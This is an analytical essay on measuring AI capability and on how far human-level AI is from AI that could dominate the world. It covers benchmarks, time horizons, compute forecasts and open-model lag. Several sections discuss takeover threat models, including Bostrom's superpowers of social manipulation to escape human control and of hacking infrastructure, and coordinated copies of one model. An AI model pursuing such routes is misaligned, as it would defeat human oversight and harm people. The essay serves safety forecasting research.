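The last two rows are the best evidence for lasting unevenness, but one covers only a month and the other, the humanoid test, is new. Developers work on failures once they become well known, so higher scores in the first two rows may reflect effort spent on those kinds of test more than general improvement. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He still expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

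The rise in robotics is harder to explain away. Williams links it to a jump in Astra's spatial reasoning, which first appeared in computer models of houses and car transmissions. An OpenAI employee then gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. An improvement in one ability seems to have carried over to another at which AI had been notably bad. If this happens often, AI's weaker abilities will catch up without anyone working on each one separately.

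The remaining gaps in AI ability are becoming harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wide range of work and writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that its gaps no longer consist of simple errors. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major mistakes in the research, but the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game. The model corrected each fault within minutes once he complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. A person who is there to check the work can supply that kind of judgement with little effort.

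The claim that jaggedness will shrink can mean that AI will stop being worse than people at some things, or that the gap between its best and worst abilities will narrow. The first can happen without the second. Suppose an AI's best ability is at 160 and its worst at 40, where 100 is the level of a human expert, and that years later they are at 500 and 110. None of its abilities is below the human level any more, but the gap between its best and worst has grown, both as a difference and as a ratio. The evidence from 2026 suggests that many of AI's weaknesses relative to people are temporary, but we can infer little from it about whether this gap is narrowing.

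### A strange kind of intelligence?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that people are a sensible standard for judging AI. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". Changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing, but other researchers found that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the altered pictures that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

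So an AI's performance on one task, whether absurdly bad or brilliant, is poor evidence of its ability on others. The empty washing machine doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at strategy, and the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that it could run a company.

Their larger claim, that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary, is more open to challenge. They say that such a scale loses much information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They cite Howard Gardner for weak correlations among people's abilities, but the positive manifold is evidence against his view, and it is even stronger among AI models. A single number therefore keeps most of the information when comparing two models, but much less when comparing a model with a person, as the two-test example showed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is well supported in that second case.

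A second reply is that if an AI beat people at every ability, the choice of scale would stop mattering, because any formula that rewards ability would rank the AI higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human brains differ from machines in design. The speed at which AI systems overcame weaknesses in 2026 is evidence against that forecast, though it doesn't refute it.

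### Are people general at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also challenge the use of human ability as a yardstick, arguing that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and handling objects, and those skills feel simple because people have them.

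Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They would replace human-level generality as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills. They expect this progress to come from specialised systems, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks should lose to one that concentrates on a few. Training on several tasks at once can also make the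 tasks interfere with each other. Their model of success is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

People's intelligence may well not be general in any absolute sense, but this matters little to a contest between people and AI. To overpower humanity, an AI would only need to be better than people at the problems over which the two would compete, and people are already capable at most of those.

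The argument for specialists is also weaker than it looks, because it relies partly on a theorem that no learning method is best across all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common, such as language, space, and cause and effect, which a general system can learn once and use everywhere. On Playground's index, general language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

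Adaptability is still useful to measure, and two of the tests described above come close to measuring it. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as a typical person. But no model had learned to put laundry into a machine after five practice sessions. AI systems learn some tasks faster than others, so a single score for adaptability would hide much the same differences as a single score for intelligence.

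## How large is the gap, and can it be measured?

In the example with four abilities, the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world was 50 points, 110 points, or negative. Those figures made sense only because every point stood for the same amount of improvement. Forecasters would need a scale like that for real AI systems to measure the real gap, and there is a good case that nobody has one.

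### What a scale has to do

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so the rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the rise from 2°C to 3°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. A ratio scale starts from a true zero, so it also makes sense to say that one value is twice another. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the same two temperatures are 293 and 283, so the higher one is about 3.5% hotter.

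Claiming that AI progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that one system is "ten times as capable" as another requires a ratio scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has neither.

A test score measures ability indirectly, because the score has to reflect what the test samples, and that in turn has to reflect the ability people care about. Scores usually still rank people correctly, but they rarely show how much better one person is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it doesn't make sense to call them 50% better. Sprinting is a rare exception, because a 100-metre time measures speed almost directly. Football is more typical, because footballing ability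 has no unit. Everyone agrees that Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, but we can't measure by how much.

### Four ways to score a model

As with exam marks, a ten-point gain on a benchmark can be a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on the task. An autopilot that steers correctly 95% of the time is as useless as one that manages 60%, so only the last fraction of a percent may matter. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes could matter far more than later improvements in its success rate.

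Elo ratings, which chess players use, come closer to a real scale. A lead of 100 points gives a player an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, whether the two players are beginners or masters. The ratings convert into odds of winning, and odds have a true zero. But how often someone wins also depends on how well the contest detects differences between the contestants. Suppose Alice and Bob apply for the same job, and Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire her, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random.

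Epoch AI says its index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that the index assumes. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts for about as much as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the second improvement would count for less than a third as much as the first. Epoch AI's researchers tried something close to a straight line, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

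Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. The index started rising faster in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models. Researchers were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at the time, and by his estimate these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. The apparent acceleration might come partly from the tests, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares eight possible growth curves, from a straight line to much steeper ones. The best-fitting curve shows how the index has grown, but it can't show whether a one-point rise represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the index.

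METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time as its unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Minutes have equal steps and a true zero. By this measure progress looks exponential, although the same results look like steady progress on other scales. Lewis calculates that each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its horizon, and Epoch AI found that a doubling went with about 5 points on its index. Five imaginary models that improved at these rates would look like this:

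| Model | Tasks completed | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 130 | 30 minutes |
| Second | 46% | 135 | 1 hour |
| Third | 52% | 140 | 2 hours |
| Fourth | 58% | 145 | 4 hours |
| Fifth | 64% | 150 | 8 hours |

If a developer released them six months apart, the first two measures would rise in a straight line and the third would shoot upwards. The last step is the same size as the others on the index, but in hours it is larger than all the progress before it.

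The same oddity appears with real models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder for them. METR's own engineers did some tasks about ten times faster than the people it hired to provide baseline times, but few would call the engineers ten times as capable. He admits that one could insist on time as the true measure, but then several orders of magnitude separate a child learning multiplication from a mathematician, and an AI could be a hundred times better than the average expert yet still far from superhuman. As an example, he asks how long an average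 physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

### What an ordering is enough for

We can answer some questions about the gap without units, such as whether an AI could dominate the world before it matched people at everything. In the earlier example, the uneven AI had two abilities past the threshold of 150 when its weakest was still at 70. If domination required only those two abilities, this AI would be able to dominate first. That would remain true however we stretched or squeezed the scale for each ability, as long as the scores stayed in the same order.

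Anyone who uses the rule that strengths can make up for weaknesses needs a common unit for all abilities, because whether an AI has an average of 150 depends on how many points a given improvement in each ability is worth. Bottlenecks are easier to reason about without units, since each ability only has to pass its own threshold.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also ranks capabilities when it informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Researchers could test whether a system meets that description by giving it and an organisation the same problems, without measuring the intelligence of either in units.

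Lewis accepts that people can sometimes rank differences too, even in a quality that has no natural unit. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. He also allows that AI measurement may be where temperature measurement was when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed and physicists had no theory for choosing a scale. But those thermometers differed only slightly, whereas measures of AI differ on the whole shape of the curve.

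For now he considers economic indicators the least bad summary. Money has a true zero, so Christiano could meaningfully estimate that a small team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. But economic effects can lag far behind what AI can do. Models' time horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

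### How wide is the human range?

The gap can be measured against the range of human intelligence. Yudkowsky pictured a line with a mouse at one end and, much further along, a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. If he is right, an AI that improves at a steady rate will spend a long time below human level and then pass all humans in a short time. AGI Friday takes seriously the possibility that AI could go from below the village idiot to far above Einstein before anyone realized it.

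The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he found this argument convincing until he saw data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for the passage from beginner to superhuman play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and other pages from the project cover more tasks:

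| Task | Range | Time machines took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Backgammon | Much of the human range | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

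Human skill at chess varies widely. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest any person has reached. By the Elo formula, a gap that size gives the stronger player odds of about 160,000 to 1.

But these histories are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's picture than they seem. Beginners and champions differ largely in how much they have practiced, while the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in general ability. Even a talented person who has just learned the rules of chess starts near the bottom. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* warns that the board games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, though it also finds gradual progress in machine translation. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* explains that for many other tasks, researchers tested programs only against experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners.

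The times in the table also depend on how fast developers were adding resources. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to more than 400 million-fold over 49 years. They estimate that effective compute, which also counts spending and better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same increase takes less than nine years. So if the range of human skill in another ability were as wide as in chess, AI could cross it several times faster today. This comparison is rough because it ignores changes in spending and improvements in chess programs during those 49 years.

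Recent models have crossed some ranges faster still. In ARC-AGI-3's games, AI went from almost no success to outplaying the median member of the public within six months. The index with separate human tiers forecasts a similarly quick climb from generalist to expert level on long practical tasks. These cases fit Yudkowsky's expectation of a quick passage, but AI could also cross a wide range this quickly if it were improving fast enough.

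Machines' progress beyond the human level is more directly relevant to the gap, and it shows that they needn't stop at that level. Chess programs kept improving for at least 11 years after they became superhuman. AI Impacts notes that AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in May 2017, and that in October DeepMind revealed a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. But nobody can convert an Elo lead into a measure of power, and playing Go doesn't require most of the abilities that a struggle for power would involve.

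### Does overtaking people make a sudden difference?

Even if nothing special happens inside an AI at human level, a very small gain in capability around that level might bring a very large gain in influence. AI Impacts describes an argument for this based on what it calls the human-competition threshold. The argument is that people do most of the world's valuable thinking, so an AI slightly worse than they are has little to offer, while one slightly better could replace them everywhere.

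AI Impacts replies that people differ greatly in skill, and that a machine's advantage over any one person varies from task to task. An AI would therefore overtake people gradually. For example, an AI that improves by 10 points a year would take one year to pass all its human competitors, starting from the lowest scorer, if they scored between 95 and 105, but ten years if they scored between 50 and 150.

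The argument depends on both Yudkowsky's picture, in which the human range is narrow, and the single-skill view, in which AI reaches that range in most tasks at about the same time. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if someone showed that people are very close together in some ability that matters almost everywhere. The game results don't suggest this, but they are also poor evidence about such an ability. Overtaking individual workers would not amount to domination either, because people can organise, and their organisations would have AI too.

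### Counting the computing power

Instead of measuring capability, Davidson measured what developers have to put in. His best guess of a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, has the advantage of a true zero and equal ratios. He arrived at it by weighing several rough clues:

| Clue | Distance it suggests |
|---|---|
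| Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' | About 10-fold |
| People with larger brains tend to have slightly higher IQs | 10-fold to 100-fold |
| Language models master some benchmarks long before others | More than 10,000-fold |
| GPT-3 was a 300-fold scale-up of GPT-2, and two more such steps might be enough | About 100,000-fold |
| Some tasks may require training on problems that take months | More than 100,000-fold |

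The estimate based on IQ involves a lot of guesswork. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 increases of 10%, which would add 120 points. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, and thinks 120 points would be enough to get from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. A model ten times as large might also need ten times as much data, and therefore 100 times as much computing power. The calculation assumes that IQ points mean the same thing far outside the tested range.

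The clues for a short distance come mainly from brains, and Davidson points out in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that this evidence assumes intelligence varies along a single line. On the many-skills view, the distance starts earlier and ends later. An AI with unusual strengths, such as a huge memory and attention that never wanders, can do its first 20% of tasks while it is still weak overall. It then has to become much more capable before it can do the tasks where those strengths don't help. Davidson suggests that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, but tractors did not bring people close to automating the rest.

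The difficulty of splitting up jobs, by contrast, tends to narrow the gap by delaying the 20% mark. If an AI can't easily take over a fifth of somebody's work, it may need to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it is useful for any of it.

Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold annual growth. At that rate, developers would cover Davidson's 10,000-fold distance in four years, half as long as in his simplest calculation, even without help from AI. But his distance ends at human-level AI in the strict sense, and he thinks AI could very likely dominate the world by then. As a rough lower bound, he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity.

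It is also unclear how much more capable a tenfold increase in effective compute would make an AI. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially if compute does, or that each equal gain might take ten times more compute than the last, or anything in between. A gap measured in compute therefore shows how much effort is needed, but the same effort could produce an AI that is slightly better than people or one that is vastly better.

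### What later models put in its place

Progress since 2023 has been faster than Davidson assumed. His model originally predicted that AI would become able to do all cognitive tasks around 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model, with newer data on computing power and algorithms, predicts this for the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replaced Davidson's estimate of the required computing power with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons. Its forecasters have to guess what horizon would let AI do all of a leading developer's programming. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, asks whether a month would be enough or it would take 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or about ten doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it recently has, it would grow from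 a month to 100 years in about three and a half years. The exponential trend makes forecasts of dates less sensitive to such guesses, but it doesn't show how different an AI with a one-month horizon would be from one with a 100-year horizon.

The project measures distance beyond human level in units of the human range. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project converts skill into standard deviations on a bell curve, so if the best person at some task is four standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is twelve above it. Fewer than one person in 10<sup>32</sup> would be that good by chance, so no human data show what twelve standard deviations would mean in practice. The definition is precise, but its equal steps come from the assumed bell curve, much as the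 equal steps in Epoch AI's index come from an assumed S-shaped curve.

The model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all of a developer's programming to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three. Eli Lifland, whose settings produced these figures, raised them to 30% and 60% to allow for things the model omits, such as automated chip production. In some simulations, AI that has automated all AI research becomes superintelligent within months, while in others progress stalls until developers get more computing power.

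METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, a factor as large as Davidson's whole distance. Neither model estimates how much of the improvement an AI would need to dominate the world, so they may predict AI progress well, but they don't show where that threshold is.

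### How much room is there above people?

AI could not cross the gap if human thinking were already close to the best possible. Some critics have made a similar argument about prediction. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote that uncertainty builds up as forecasters look further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. An AI that can't predict much further ahead than people would have little advantage in planning.

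In systems where small errors grow quickly, such as the weather, an enormous advantage in resources gives only a modest advantage in foresight. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the errors in the initial measurements makes the forecast useful for two more days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only about 20 days.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review of research on expertise, Kaj Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them. When experts imagine how a situation will unfold, they typically handle about three causes and six steps. One professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts named only two of these factors and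 relied mostly on ideology. The professor's main error was expecting the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. He had considered just one more factor than the weaker experts, and considering another might have corrected his mistake. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, though when Sotala wrote, nobody had found a flexible way to combine so many different kinds of knowledge.

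Tetlock's forecasting tournament also suggests room for improvement. The best forecasters reduced their error score from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 in the second, and forecasters who shared information in teams did better than those who worked alone. An AI could pursue many lines of inquiry at once and share results between them much faster than people can read one another's notes.

The benefits of ability also don't seem to run out near the top of the human range. Sotala cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of people in the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability and 7.5% of those in the highest quarter. In a group selected as the top 1 in 10,000, 19% did. Human brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it would be a strange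 coincidence if those constraints stopped evolution just where more intelligence stopped being useful.

Some things may still be out of reach for any mind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is practically impossible, and they asked how anyone could know what the 20th century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. But they distinguished this from warfare and poker, where better decisions reliably improve the odds even though nobody can be sure of winning. A small advantage can be enough to win most of a long series of such contests. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent rounds will win most of them about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 rounds the figure is over 99.9%.

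Things that seem unpredictable can also become predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and an AI might find patterns in human behaviour that people have missed. It could also respond to surprises. Superforecasters may not have been able to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock thinks they could have predicted much of what followed. Sotala therefore compares a capable AI to a strong chess player, who can't work out the whole game from the first move but keeps finding better replies than the opponent.

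This is a convincing case that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how far beyond it an AI would have to be before it could dominate the world. The outcome of a world war might depend on a modest improvement in planning, or on factories and soldiers that no amount of planning could replace. Sotala also left open what other technology would exist by then, such as specialised AI that could detect and respond to a hostile system.

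## Which abilities would world domination require?

How far an AI is from being able to dominate the world depends on which abilities domination requires. In the four-ability example, the uneven AI was 30 points short if domination required only its two strongest abilities and 110 points short if it required all four. Bostrom made the best-known attempt to identify the required abilities.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

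*Superintelligence 8*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought might be particularly important to an AI trying to take control.

| Superpower | What the AI would gain from it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Greater intelligence |
| Strategising | Distant goals, despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Support from people, and freedom from their control |
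| Hacking | Computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the rest |

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could hack better than any living person wouldn't have a hacking superpower if the world's security experts, working together and using their own AI, were still better.

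But he didn't think an AI would have to start with all six abilities, because it could use some of them to gain others. For example, an AI with poor social skills might be good enough at AI research to improve them. An AI that earned enough money could pay people to do whatever it did badly. If it is easy to make up for a missing ability in these ways, the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world depends mostly on the AI's best ability. If it is hard, any missing ability could be a bottleneck.

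Members of the reading group disagreed about how much power wealth alone would give an AI. One worried about a trading program that could only buy and sell, yet ended up owning trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant, and that people would go back to buying shares in person and on paper. That is a good reply about money, which is useful only as long as other people accept it, but a weaker one about technical knowledge, which other people can't make worthless.

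Bostrom also asked what an agent could achieve if it was patient, careful about catastrophic risks and had no opponents. He thought human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to take over much of the reachable universe. If he is right, people have long been clever enough to control the world's future, and no single group does so because other groups stop it. An AI would then need more than human-level ability mainly to overcome resistance, so the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world depends on how strong that resistance is.

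### Better than the best groups of people

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, proposes a shorter list. Its author thinks people should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own and are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Such an agent would be able to:

- predict how people and groups will behave
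- persuade people, delegate work and build coalitions
- plan and gather resources over years, and change the plan when circumstances change.

World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills. An AI could have them and still be worse than people at many other things. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube with robot hands, it could pay or persuade someone to do it. World domination therefore doesn't require AI that matches humans at everything. The author expects AI agents to pose no existential risk until they match people at strategy, but thinks they probably would soon after.

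A commenter objected that people will have AI too. If AI tools make human groups better strategists, the level of ability an agent needs to beat them keeps rising, and agents might never reach it, however capable they become. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but didn't expect it, because an AI could adopt most of the same improvements.

Suppose the best human groups score 100 at strategy and an AI agent scores 120. If new tools raise the groups to 130 and the agent can't benefit from them, it falls 10 points behind. If the agent also gains 30 points from the tools, it stays 20 ahead. The objection therefore depends on whether people can improve in ways that an AI can't copy. The author mentions devices that connect brains to computers and genetic enhancement of children as examples. Legal authority might be a better example, since people already have it and can refuse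 to share it.

Another commenter pointed out that a clever agent running on a laptop, with hardly any money, would be no threat. The author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the definition includes the resources an agent needs to act. This makes the definition more relevant to domination, but testing the software alone can't show whether an AI meets it. The same program might be harmless on the laptop but, as the commenter conceded, able to do a fair amount of damage with $10 billion.

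### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom wrote in 2009 that humans dominate the Earth because of their ingenuity, not because of strong muscles or sharp teeth. Even if that is true of the species, its cleverest members don't necessarily have the most power.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

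Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, regardless of how well the president schemes. AI systems are becoming smarter because developers train them on valuable tasks such as programming, and Patel doesn't think skill at these tasks is strongly correlated with power.

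Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. The correlation between countries is weak evidence, because rich countries can afford better schools and health care, which raise test scores. The example of Trevithick is more convincing. If AI is like him, the benefits of its intelligence will go mostly to the companies and countries that use it. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

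A commenter replied that Patel's argument about groups applies to AI, because one model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies. People have to combine different talents to achieve anything large. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a successful politician may not know what physics makes possible, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI could understand both physics and politics, and its copies could pursue the same goals without negotiating.

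If a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI, each ten times as fast as a person and working 168 hours a week instead of 40, together they would do the work of about 420,000 full-time employees. That would be an extraordinary research laboratory, but the largest companies employ more people than that, and none of them is close to dominating the world. The copies might coordinate much better than a company's staff, though they would also share the same blind spots. Numbers and speed are a good answer to the claim that a single mind can't do much, but they don't give an AI the authority that Patel thinks power depends on. The AI would have to win that authority from people or find a way to dominate without it.

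In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They propose replacing the "slippery" idea of intelligence with two separate ideas, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

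Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They criticise forecasters who dismiss such obstacles on the grounds that a superintelligence would be all-powerful.

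Their argument is well supported for the benefits of AI, which mostly reach people through hospitals, firms and governments, but it is less reassuring about domination. An AI that needed official approval or public trust would face the same delays as a new drug, but one that relied on hacking might not. Slow institutions would be slow to build defences too, and an organisation that adopted AI faster than others would gain an advantage over them. Kapoor and colleagues recognise the need for defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected protection against the risks of AI.

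### How far behind are the followers?

Domination is relative, so an AI that could dominate a world without similar systems might be unable to dominate one where everyone else was only a month behind. Researchers can measure part of an AI's lead by comparing the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

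Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it partly reflects the timing of releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in particular abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds an estimate for cyber abilities and also reports that the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

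| Source | What the tests measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

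Open models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, which matters if domination requires hacking. The estimated lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because some developers prepare their models for the public questions, in which case the private ones are a better measure of ability.

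These figures don't measure one developer's lead over its closest rival, which may be much shorter, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index. The leaders' lead over open-weight models may be longer than the table shows because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

These leads are small in terms of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 93-day lead means having about 1.8 times as much of it, and a 177-day lead about 3 times as much. But if growth sped up to ten orders of magnitude a year and the leader stayed 93 days ahead, it would have about 350 times as much. So a lead that is harmless now could become decisive if progress accelerates and the lead stays equally long.

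### Can anyone pull ahead if progress is gradual?

If many competitors improve gradually and learn from one another, none of them seems likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued that one of them still might. He assumed that AI's effects would be like those of the Industrial Revolution, but would come 10 to 100 times as fast.

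Kokotajlo thought that a country 30 years ahead of the rest could plausibly have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Such leads are fairly common among technology companies, and he thought that a company might keep one for several years by not sharing its discoveries.

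*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* rejects its author's earlier argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leading company has 300 useful discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 new ones a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 a year and can make up the 300 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries.

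So a general acceleration doesn't bring the leader any closer to domination. In this example, a lead of 3,000 discoveries takes 30 years to build at the old speed and three years at the new one. A leader that is 300 discoveries ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs at either speed.

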